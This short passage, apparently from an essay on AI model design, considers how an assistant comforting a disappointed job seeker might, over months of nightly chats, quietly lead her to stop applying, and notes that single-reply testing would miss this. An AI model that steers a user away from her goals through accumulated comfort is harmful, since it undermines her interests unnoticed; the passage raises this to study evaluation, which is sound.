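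The assistant can also comfort her without advising her to want less. It can agree that losing out hurts without telling her that the job was never worth having. If it does recommend giving up, it should tell her the odds and who gains, because she may act on the recommendation. In practice, comfort and advice to give up can be hard to separate. She might ask only for comfort every night until spring, get it, and never apply for anything. The assistant would not have told her to give up in any single reply, so a tester would have to read months of her conversations to find out whether it had ever offered to help her apply.
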